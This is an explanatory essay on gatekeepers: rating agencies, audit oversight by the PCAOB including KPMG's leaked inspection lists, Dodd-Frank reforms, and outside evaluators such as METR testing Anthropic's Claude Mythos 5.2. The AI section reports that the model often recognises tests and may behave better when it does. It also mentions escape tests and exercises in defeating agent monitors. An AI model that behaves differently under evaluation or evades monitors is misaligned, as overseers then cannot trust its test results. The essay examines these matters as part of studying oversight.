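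As Fitch's market share rose, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings explained less of the variation in bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the test, when Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade. The ratio was only 2.2 when Fitch's share was high.

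Rating shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly all of these bonds whether or not the issuer paid. Ratios from companies' accounts predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that the ratings had deteriorated, not that defaults had become harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn also predicted Fitch's later growth from its 1995 market share alone, to reduce the risk that changes in ratings had caused the growth.

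In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) disputed the finding. After adjusting for unobserved differences between industries, they found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Research on government bonds is also mixed. According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did.

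Competition may work better where customers can quickly see who was right. Becker and Milbourn note that share analysts make short-term predictions and seem to improve with more competition, whereas a bond may not mature until 20 years after its first rating. They also cite a study which found that ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P entered a market that one agency had dominated.

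Concern for reputation does not always make ratings more accurate. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang found that after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, rating agencies gave lower corporate ratings and more false warnings, and investors learned less from their downgrades. The pattern was stronger where Fitch's market share was low and Moody's and S&P had more reputation to protect. An agency worried about its reputation may prefer to be too harsh, since investors are more likely to remember a default it missed than one it wrongly predicted.

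### The rating agencies' market share after 2008

The ratings of mortgage securities were a far more public failure than Kanebo's accounts, but the large agencies did not lose their customers as ChuoAoyama did. In March 2008, SEC commissioner Paul Atkins said three agencies held more than 90% of the market. In the SEC's annual figures from the early 2020s, Moody's, S&P and Fitch still accounted for more than 90% of outstanding ratings, although smaller agencies had gained market share in securities backed by mortgages and other loans.

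These figures show that customers did not abandon the three agencies for smaller competitors. They cannot show a loss that all three shared, such as the collapse in demand for new mortgage securities. They also combine many kinds of ratings, and investors who no longer trusted the agencies' mortgage ratings might reasonably have kept using their ratings of companies and governments.

Rules that required some investors to rely on ratings are probably part of the explanation. The agencies' customers also had fewer alternatives. A company leaving Andersen or ChuoAoyama could hire another large audit firm whose reputation was intact, but an issuer leaving Moody's in 2008 would have found that S&P and Fitch had made the same mistakes.

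## What the Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank reforms changed

Congress legislated rather than rely on reputation alone to keep gatekeepers honest. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, eight months after Enron's bankruptcy, dealt mainly with auditors. Part of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010, dealt with rating agencies.

### Rules written with Enron in mind

Many provisions of Sarbanes-Oxley correspond to a particular failure at Enron.

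| Weakness at Enron | What the 2002 law requires | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen earned more from consulting than from the audit | Auditors may not sell audit clients many services, including bookkeeping, valuations and internal audit | They may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves |
| Managers could hire and dismiss the auditor | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The money still comes from the company |
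| A partner could spend a career on one client | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must change every five years | The audit firm can stay indefinitely |
| The board's safeguards existed largely on paper | Managers report on the company's internal controls, and the auditor gives its own opinion on them | Smaller companies do not need the auditor's opinion |
| Vinson & Elkins agreed not to question the accounting | Lawyers must report evidence of a serious violation to the company's leaders, and to its directors if necessary | They have no duty to tell the SEC |
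| The SEC did not review three years of annual reports | The SEC must review each listed company's filings at least once every three years | It still leaves the numbers to the auditor |

The law also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, audit firms had reviewed one another's work under a scheme run by their own profession. The PCAOB's current chairman said in *Chairman Logothetis Statement on the PCAOB’s Draft Strategic Goals and Objectives* (Logothetis, 2026) that "independent audit oversight did not exist". The PCAOB registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes their auditing standards, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least every three years.

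Most of these rules address leniency towards a paying client. Inspection also addresses laziness, because an inspector can see how much work an auditor did without waiting for a client to collapse. In the worked model of two checkers, a regulator who could see their effort needed only a small fine to keep both working hard.

### Whether audits improved

Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, used share prices to test whether investors trusted accounts more once the PCAOB was overseeing the auditor. A company's share price usually rises when it announces unexpectedly high profits, but it rises less if investors suspect that managers made up some of the profit. Oversight reached companies at different times, depending on when their financial year ended, who audited them and when inspections of that auditor began. Gipper and colleagues could therefore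 compare companies already under oversight with companies that were not yet, which makes it less likely that another event of those years explains the result. They found that after oversight began, prices reacted more strongly to profit news and trading increased around the filing of annual reports.

The study measures what investors believed, and investors can be wrong, as buyers of AAA mortgage securities were. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, looked at the audits themselves. Foreign companies with shares listed in the United States need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and more often reported serious weaknesses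 in clients' controls, and their clients' accounts showed less sign of manipulation. Countries that refuse inspectors may also have weaker courts and regulators, which could account for part of the gap. In 2022 the PCAOB secured the ability to inspect firms based in China, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*.

Some of the benefit came from auditors who quit. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, counted more than 600 audit firms with fewer than 100 listed clients that left the market after the law passed. Compared with the small firms that stayed, they were more likely to have avoided registering with the PCAOB or to have broken its rules, and reviews of their work had found more severe problems. Their former clients were then more likely to receive a warning from the new auditor that they might not survive.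 A new auditor may be cautious with any unfamiliar client, so the warnings alone are weak evidence, but together with the departing firms' records they suggest that the prospect of inspection drove out some of the worst auditors.

Evidence for the other provisions is weaker. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) found no sign that audits get worse over a partner's five-year term, and little sign that they improve when a new partner takes over. Either partners do not become too friendly with clients within five years, or rotation comes soon enough to prevent it. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that later had to correct their accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weaknesses while the accounts were wrong, when a warning would have helped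 investors.

Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in *SOX after Ten Years*. They concluded that financial reporting had probably improved, but that research could not firmly credit the law because accounting standards, stock exchange rules and public attention had changed at about the same time. The direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, although they declined over the years. Critics had blamed the law for discouraging risk-taking and for a fall in the number of companies listing on US stock markets. Coates and Srinivasan found the evidence on both claims inconclusive, and they did not think anyone could yet say whether the law's benefits exceeded its costs.

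### What a deficiency rate measures

The PCAOB's inspection results are the most widely used measure of audit quality in the United States. Inspectors review the auditor's file on parts of an audit, usually the riskier or more complicated ones, and judge whether the work supports the opinion, but they do not repeat the audit. The most serious kind of finding in the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the firm signed its opinion on the accounts or the internal controls without enough evidence.

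The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) reports, for example, that Deloitte had not tested any controls over the accuracy of the prices that a client used to record revenue in some of its business units. Such a deficiency means that the auditor did not do enough to know whether the prices were correct, and they may well have been.

PCAOB inspectors often cannot tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because they see only the auditor's papers and the company's public disclosures and have no direct access to its managers or books. Unlike the engineering colleges in Gujarat, they depend on the evidence that the auditor collected. Inspection is therefore good at exposing work the auditor skipped but poor at exposing a forged document that fooled the auditor. It does sometimes lead to corrections; after the 2024 inspections, one of EY's clients restated its accounts and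 EY reissued its report, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026).

The PCAOB published its latest results for the six largest firms on August 13, 2026. They cover inspections in 2025, mostly of audits for financial years ending in 2024. The table's figures come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | Deficient audits in 2025 | 2025 rate | 2024 rate | 2023 rate |
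|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3 of 64 | 5% | 14% | 21% |
| EY | 3 of 64 | 5% | 28% | 37% |
| PwC | 6 of 64 | 9% | 16% | 18% |
| KPMG | 8 of 64 | 13% | 20% | 26% |
| Grant Thornton | 9 of 27 | 33% | 48% | 54% |
| BDO | 10 of 29 | 34% | 60% | 86% |

These rates don't measure the share of each firm's audits that are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose audits where they expect trouble. Suppose a firm audits 1,000 clients, 100 of them risky. If a quarter of the risky clients' audits are deficient, and 2% of the others are, the firm has 43 deficient audits, or 4.3% of the total. If inspectors pick 48 risky audits and 12 others at random, they will find about 12 deficiencies in 60 audits, a rate of 20%. If they pick 30 of each the next year, the rate will drop to about 14% even though no audit has improved.

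The PCAOB cautions that the audits it selects for inspection are not a representative sample and that results are not necessarily comparable between years or firms. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) makes a similar point. The center represents the audit industry, which has an obvious interest in saying so, but the point is correct.

Readers can use the PCAOB's reports on Deloitte, EY and KPMG, three of the Big Four, to separate the audits that inspectors chose for their risk from the others. Most of the others were picked at random, and a team that studies particular topics picked a few. These are the combined figures for the three firms.

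| Inspection year | Deficient among audits chosen for risk | Deficient among other audits |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 39 of 128 (30%) | 10 of 45 (22%) |
| 2024 | 38 of 144 (26%) | 2 of 47 (4%) |
| 2025 | 14 of 144 (10%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |

In 2025 the second group included 36 randomly selected audits, and inspectors found no deficiencies in any of them. That is encouraging, but the sample is too small to show that deficiencies are rare. If 8% of these firms' ordinary audits were deficient, inspectors would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in a sample of 36. They also reviewed only part of each audit.

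### The fall from 20% to 8%

The combined rate for the Big Four was 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, doubts that audits improved that much in a year. He calculated in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that such a drop would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times, and that the earlier trend pointed to a rate between 14% and 17%. The mix of audits does not explain the drop either, since inspectors selected the same number of audits based on risk at Deloitte, EY and KPMG in both years.

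Kramer suspects that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. An audit firm sees a draft of its inspection report and can ask the PCAOB to remove findings, then appeal to the SEC. Both steps are secret. The PCAOB dated all four reports on the same day in 2025, but in 2026 it dated them across nine weeks. EY, whose report came last, also had the steepest improvement. The PCAOB's chairman, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, and neither body has disclosed whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm. Kramer acknowledges that this theory is "one speculation on top of another".

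Some of the timing counts against this explanation. Bloomberg Tax's *Major Audit Flaws Drop in Early Inspections From US Regulator* (2025) reported that the PCAOB's acting chair saw fewer flaws in September 2025, and Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025) reported that a few days later EY forecast a flaw rate below 10%. The present chairman did not take office until February 2026. But the SEC had pushed out the previous chair in July 2025, so inspectors could already have felt pressure when they drafted their findings.

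Among audits that inspectors did not choose for their risk, most of the improvement came between the 2023 and 2024 inspections. The PCAOB published the 2024 results in March 2025, while the previous chair was still in charge. The numbers are small, but the improvement appears to have begun before the leadership changed. EY attributes its own results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

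Stricter inspection may also have exaggerated the earlier problem. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the Big Four's combined rate as 12% in 2020, rising to 26% in 2022. Audit quality is unlikely to have halved in two years and then tripled in the next three. Part of the recent fall is probably real, but the rate depends on how strict the inspectors are as well as on how good the audits are, and outsiders cannot separate the two.

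Not every result has been so good. According to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*, an international group of audit regulators found slightly more listed-company audits with problems in its 2025 survey than a year earlier. Dodd-Frank also gave the PCAOB oversight of brokerage firms' audits. Its inspectors found faults in 66% of those they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% in 2024, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

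### How KPMG obtained the inspection list

Inspections keep auditors careful only if the auditors do not know which files the inspectors will open. A firm with 1,000 clients that learns which 60 audits will be inspected can tidy up those 60 and neglect the rest. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG had lists of which of its audits would be inspected.

KPMG had done badly in inspections, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB employee who brought confidential inspection plans. Over the next two years, other PCAOB staff passed on lists of audits due for inspection, and at least one of them hoped for a job at KPMG. In 2016, senior KPMG partners used a list to have colleagues go back over audits the firm had already signed, so that the papers would be in better order when the inspectors arrived. The partners took advantage of the short period auditors have after signing to assemble their final file.

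The leak came out in early 2017 through KPMG, not the PCAOB. A KPMG partner who had been told that a client was on the new list reported the leak inside the firm, and KPMG informed the authorities and dismissed the people involved. In 2019 it paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC, which had also found KPMG auditors cheating on training exams.

A PCAOB inspector who hopes to work for an audit firm has a reason to please it, much as an audit partner has a reason to please a client. The PCAOB recruits experienced auditors because they know how to read an audit file, so it cannot easily hire only outsiders. The leak also makes KPMG's inspection results from those years hard to interpret. If the PCAOB had not discovered the leak, a lower deficiency rate would have looked like proof that inspection was working.

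### The PCAOB at the end of 2026

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five board members and must approve its budget and rules. Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove a member only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in 2010. The PCAOB's money comes mainly from fees on listed companies and brokerage firms, not from the audit firms it inspects. This arrangement makes its inspectors more independent of the audit firms than of the SEC.

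In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. That July, the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, pushed out the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC names new PCAOB chairman and board members marking leadership shift*. In January 2026 the SEC named four new members and kept one, George Botic. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor whose term runs until October 2030. Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB swears in board member Kyle Hauptman* that Hauptman, the last of the four, joined in August.

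The PCAOB set its 2026 budget at $362.1 million, 9.4% less than in 2025, and planned to cut its staff from 864 to 817, according to its *Statement in Support of the Board's 2026 Budget*. Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'* puts the cuts at $6 million for inspections and $4 million for enforcement. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, reported that in November the board approved a $350 million budget for 2027. The SEC still has to approve that budget, which would be about 12% lower than in 2025.

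The PCAOB's plan for 2026 to 2030 directs enforcement towards misconduct that has caused demonstrable financial harm. This gives up some of the advantage of inspection, because fines that come only after investors have lost money need to be much larger, and the board's fines have never been large. Under Williams it imposed $83 million in penalties over audits, which Cornerstone Research calculates was 76% of all such penalties in the board's 23-year history. That implies a total of about $109 million, roughly twice what Andersen earned from Enron in a single year.

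*PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the board also planned to close the office that represented investors. The board proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The quality control standard that included the rule takes effect on December 15, after the SEC gave its final approval in November. Notices from CPA Practice Advisor (2026) show that the board is still acting against some firms, and in November it canceled more audit firms' registrations at once than ever before.

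Logothetis wants inspectors to concentrate on the main risks in each audit. In CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair Jim Logothetis addresses the board’s credibility problem*, he uses Coca-Cola, a former client, as an example, saying inspectors there would focus on income tax. He says inspections would be no less rigorous and might cover more files. The approach makes sense when staff is limited, but an auditor who can guess where the inspector will look has less reason to be careful elsewhere. The change would also make future deficiency rates harder to compare with current ones.

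### What Dodd-Frank changed about ratings

The rating provisions of Dodd-Frank address several weaknesses in the mortgage market before 2008.

Dodd-Frank ordered federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, in order to end what Partnoy called the "regulatory license". The SEC did not finish removing them from its own rules until 2023. The order did not apply to the states, which regulate insurers, so an insurer's capital requirement can still depend on the ratings of the bonds it holds.

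Clayton's findings had gone only to the banks that paid for them. Since June 2015, any seller that hires an outside firm to review the loans or similar assets backing a rated security must publish the findings at least five business days before the first sale. The reviewer must also sign a certificate describing what it checked, how, and what it found, and the rating agency publishes the certificate with its rating. A separate rule requires issuers of publicly registered securities to disclose which loans broke the lending guidelines and who decided to include them, instead of only warning in the prospectus that a "substantial number" of loans broke the guidelines.

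Under these rules, investors and rating agencies would have seen Clayton's 28% figure, but the problem of small samples would have remained. The law does not require sellers to hire an outside reviewer for every deal, and it sets no minimum for how many loans a reviewer must examine, so a seller who expects bad results can still ask for a smaller review.

An SEC rule from 2009, which predates Dodd-Frank, requires a bank that gives data on a structured security to the agency it has hired to make the same data available to rival agencies. A rival can then publish its own rating and expose an inflated one. This could make the hired agency more careful, as competition from Egan-Jones may have done with S&P. But the rival has to do the work without a fee from the issuer, and few have done so. It would also rely on the bank's data, so it could catch a lenient judgement more easily than a false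 figure.

Rating agencies had faced little risk of being sued, and Dodd-Frank made it easier for investors to bring a fraud case against them. Investors now need only show good reason to think that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts or to get them verified by someone independent. The largest payments, however, came from cases over mortgage ratings that the Justice Department based on a 1989 banking statute and that states joined. S&P agreed in 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle, and Moody's agreed in 2017 to pay about $864 million.

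### More cautious, less informative ratings

Dimitrov and colleagues (2015) found that corporate ratings became lower and less informative after Dodd-Frank, with more false warnings. This is the main evidence against exposing rating agencies to a greater threat of liability. The researchers compared ratings of US corporate bonds before and after July 2010 and counted a "false warning" whenever an agency gave a speculative grade to a company that did not default within a year. They judged how much investors learned from a downgrade by how far bond and share prices fell when an agency announced it.

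Fear of lawsuits, like concern for its reputation, can lead a rating agency to rate companies too harshly. Investors gain little, because a low rating no longer distinguishes weak companies from sound ones, and sound companies may have to pay more to borrow.

There are two reasons for caution about this result. First, the law passed as the economy was recovering from a deep recession, when fewer companies default and a low rating is more likely to look like a false alarm. Dimitrov and colleagues adjusted for economic conditions and found that the effect grew stronger as the law became more certain to pass, which makes the recovery a less likely explanation. The second problem, which is harder to resolve, is that their data cover only corporate bonds, whose ratings had held up fairly well before 2008. The study therefore cannot show whether the law improved the mortgage-security ratings that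 prompted it.

### The liability rule that lasted a few days

Congress also tried to make rating agencies liable as experts. In a registered public offering, investors can sue the auditor over misleading accounts in the offering documents without proving fraud, though the auditor can defend itself by showing that it investigated reasonably. A long-standing SEC rule exempted rating agencies from this liability, and Dodd-Frank repealed the exemption.

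An expert is liable in this way only after consenting in writing to appear in the offering documents. In July 2010 the big rating agencies refused to consent. Other SEC rules required sellers of asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings on which a sale depended, so without the agencies' consent nobody could make a registered sale. New public deals stopped within days, and Ford's lending arm asked the SEC for help. On July 22, the day after the president signed the law, SEC staff said they would not recommend action against sellers who left the ratings out. This concession was meant to last six months, but in November the staff extended it indefinitely, and it remains in effect despite attempts to restore the liability.

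The agencies won by withholding their approval, the gatekeeper's veto that Kraakman described. Congress had made them liable without providing a substitute for that approval, which many investors then required before buying. Auditors accept expert liability, but they cannot refuse in the same way, because their business is selling the audits that the law requires listed companies to have.

### A public board to assign the raters

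In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more radical change, proposed by Senator Al Franken. Issuers would still have paid for ratings, but a public board would have chosen the agency that gave each new structured security its first rating. The board could have sent more work to the agencies with the best records. Issuers could not have shopped for that first rating, and agencies would have lost their main reason to please issuers.

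The final law replaced the proposal with an order for the SEC to study it, then introduce an assignment system unless it found a better alternative. SEC staff published the study in December 2012 without recommending one. The SEC held a public discussion the following year but has never adopted an assignment system.

Opponents argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to improve, that investors might treat an assigned rating as the government's own, and that a board would struggle to judge accuracy because a bond can take many years to default. The last objection is the most serious, since a board that cannot measure accuracy can only assign work at random. Yet random assignment was part of what worked in Gujarat, where results were published in 2013, after the SEC's staff had finished its work. A board could not have re-checked a rating as quickly as a pollution reading,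 but it could have had someone re-check the loan data behind the rating.

### Failures since the reforms

KPMG approved the accounts of Silicon Valley Bank on February 24, 2023, and the bank failed on March 10. Its annual report disclosed that bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their recorded value, a loss almost as large as its $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules allowed the bank to leave that loss out of its profits. Moody's still rated it investment grade two days before it failed. The case is closer to a gap in what audits cover than to Enron's fraud. An audit opinion covers whether the accounts follow the rules, and few depositors read about the disclosed loss until others began to leave.

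First Brands, an American maker of car parts, went bankrupt in September 2025 with more than $10 billion of debt. BDO had approved its accounts for 2024 a few months earlier. After the bankruptcy, investigators began to examine whether the company had raised money more than once on the same customer invoices. Because First Brands was privately owned, the PCAOB's inspections did not cover its audit, and BDO's deficiency rate for listed clients doesn't show whether that audit was sound. Moody's and S&P had warned of risk in general by rating the company's debt as speculative, but they had not warned that it might be reusing invoices to raise money.

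Tricolor, which sold cars to people with weak credit and financed the purchases, had collapsed earlier that month. Some of the securities backed by its loans had AAA ratings. Prosecutors later charged its chief executive and other managers with pledging the same loans to several lenders and falsifying data about them. The rules that followed Clayton's testimony are a poor defence against this kind of fraud. A reviewer who opens the files in one pool can confirm that each loan exists and matches the data, but discovering that another lender has a claim on it would require comparing the pools.

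More lending now also depends on private ratings, which the agency shows only to the borrower, the investors and their regulators. The number of privately rated investments held by US insurers roughly tripled between 2019 and 2023. When analysts at the insurance regulators' national association graded some of these investments themselves, the private ratings were on average two to three steps higher than the analysts' grades. Private ratings have the same conflict of interest as other ratings paid for by the issuer, but lack their main benefit, which is that the public can see them. When a privately rated borrower fails, other investors may never learn what grade it had.

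## How AI companies, outside evaluators and government institutes rely on one another

Outside tests of AI models resemble private credit ratings in that the company and the tester usually agree the terms in a confidential contract, and the public learns only what they release. Enough is public about one recent model, however, to follow it through several checks. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos.

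### The checks on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's own tests covered the widest range of subjects, from biology and cybersecurity to honesty and attempts to escape from a sealed test environment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes a biology exercise in which 27 of 32 participants said they could not have finished their task within 16 hours without the model. But graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that Anthropic had not clearly said what score would have crossed it.

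A more general problem is that the model often recognises when it is being tested. Anthropic gave 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit a high score for test awareness, meaning that the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a choice it made. The figure for its previous model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. Anthropic acknowledges that this affects its confidence in the results. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gives little indication of how differently the model would otherwise have behaved. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its results could mislead every organisation that tests it, however independent those organisations are.

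METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. Before the release of Mythos 5.2, it examined how far the model could speed up or take over AI research, a narrower question than Anthropic's. METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but that it probably could not fully automate AI research. METR based the first conclusion mainly on its own test, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and on a questionnaire it sent to Anthropic and an interview with one of the company's researchers.

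METR drafted a summary for the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Its observations date from September 23, almost seven weeks before the release. METR called the version it tested "Model 3 Early", which suggests that Anthropic kept developing the model afterwards. Such changes can matter. When the UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and then the final one, it found a substantial gap in ability between them.

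METR had ten business days to test each of the two preceding models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, through an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model and receive its replies. In its summary of the Opus 5.5 tests, METR (2026) said it had not tried to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies, or to assess whether the model had particular alignment properties, meaning roughly whether it would pursue the goals its developers intended.

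Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR also studied Anthropic, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews and examined the company's internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

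The UK AI Security Institute also tested Mythos 5.2, and the card covers this work in its alignment chapter. Anthropic's July card for an earlier model, Opus 5, listed the institute's tests on a cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks, alongside five of Anthropic's own cyber evaluations. Both sets of institute results appear in documents that Anthropic wrote.

The table compares Anthropic's own review with METR's two assessments.

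| | Anthropic's review | METR's test before release | METR's work inside Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology, cybersecurity, AI research, alignment and other risks | Ability to speed up or automate AI research | How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic |
| Access and time | Full access as developer | API access; ten business days for each of the two preceding models | Interviews and internal data over eleven weeks |
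| What it took from Anthropic | Everything | Questionnaire answers and an interview, besides METR's own tests | Internal figures and staff accounts |
| Freedom to publish | Anthropic decides | Anthropic could edit; METR approved the final text | Anthropic could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Stated limits | Test awareness affects confidence in the results | For Opus 5.5, no verdict on thresholds or alignment | High uncertainty; the true speed-up could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times |

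These checks did not all agree. METR published its inside assessment on November 5. Four days later, in the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic did not treat the model as crossing its threshold for accelerating AI research. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate, but tentatively accepted the company's judgement that the risk from misalignment remained low.

### What the survey of practice found

Few evaluators have had the access that METR had at Anthropic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed outside assessment of the most capable AI models as of December 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model requests and read its replies, often with the same access as any member of the public. This is called black-box access because the evaluator cannot see the model's inner workings or how the company trained it. A few government institutes had also seen models'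 written reasoning or internal documents.

When companies shared private information, they usually did so under confidential, individually negotiated contracts, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Some system cards did not name the evaluators. Most tests were done only once, although companies often updated their systems afterwards without letting evaluators test them again. Evaluators concentrated on what models could do and seldom examined how a company made safety decisions, whether its staff took safety seriously, or whether its safeguards worked across a whole product.

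The many people who wrote the paper include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI models or other products. They know these arrangements first-hand, but some of their employers could gain from the expanded auditing the paper recommends. Still, the paper's description of practice is close to what evaluators have disclosed about the terms they work under.

Some of this changed during 2026, at least for METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the danger of AI agents acting against their developers' wishes inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, a broader task than testing a single model. METR's *Updates* lists three-week exercises in which an evaluator tried to defeat the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like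 access" for a METR team. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and had begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the METR team had six members, who used company equipment in Anthropic's offices.

METR's tests of the latest Claude models were still short, and Anthropic still decides which evaluators get access. The new arrangements involve a few large developers, and one evaluator takes part more than any other, so they provide little evidence of how a smaller evaluator fares when it asks for access.

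### Deeper access and less public evidence

METR now sees much more evidence than it used to, but readers cannot check much of it. In its report on February and March, METR stated that companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. By November this was no longer true. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

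Readers are in a better position than investors were with Clayton's loan reviews, because many investors did not know the reviews existed. But readers have to trust METR's judgement. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic argues that evaluators are useful because it cannot publish everything. Some details could help criminals or competitors, so it shows those details to an evaluator, who then gives the public a reasoned conclusion, much as a financial auditor does. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that the comparison with auditing is premature. Cotra argues that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on private judgements.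 Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or reject. Researchers who cannot see the evidence will also find it harder to develop the standards that auditors would need.

Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An outsider who doubts METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress cannot repeat METR's work the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat could repeat an auditor's reading.

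### Fees, computing credits and donors

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. This policy removes the conflict of interest that was most obvious in finance. Not every evaluator has the same policy, and Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators sometimes depend on the companies for funding. Fees also matter more for Accenture, a commercial consulting firm, than for METR, which relies on donations.

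AI companies give METR free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. METR needs some of these to test the companies' models, so those amount to access rather than payment. But it also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and it would otherwise have to pay for those. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that the tokens are worth millions of dollars and that an organisation that accepts them is not independent. At Mythos 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, $1 million would buy 25 billion output tokens.

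METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If Gyges's estimate is roughly right, losing one company's free tokens would inconvenience METR but probably not threaten its survival. Andersen stood to lose $52 million a year if Enron left, and the partners in charge of the audit had their own careers at stake. The free tokens seem to give METR a weaker reason to be lenient than Andersen had.

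METR does not accept donations from employees of leading AI companies or donations made at their direction, but Gyges objects to a possible link with investors. According to Gyges, METR received $10 million from a program at the research organisation RAND that was funded by Coefficient Giving, whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR but concedes that there is no proof. Even if the money did take this route, a donor with shares in Anthropic might want a severe evaluator, a lenient one or neither, so the link is a reason for disclosure but not evidence that a finding changed.

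The UK AI Security Institute also funds METR, and METR has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control. One layer of review therefore partly pays for another, and a public body may be slower to criticise an evaluator it has funded. Neither source of money, however, gives METR a reason to favour Anthropic.

### Friends, former colleagues and the next invitation

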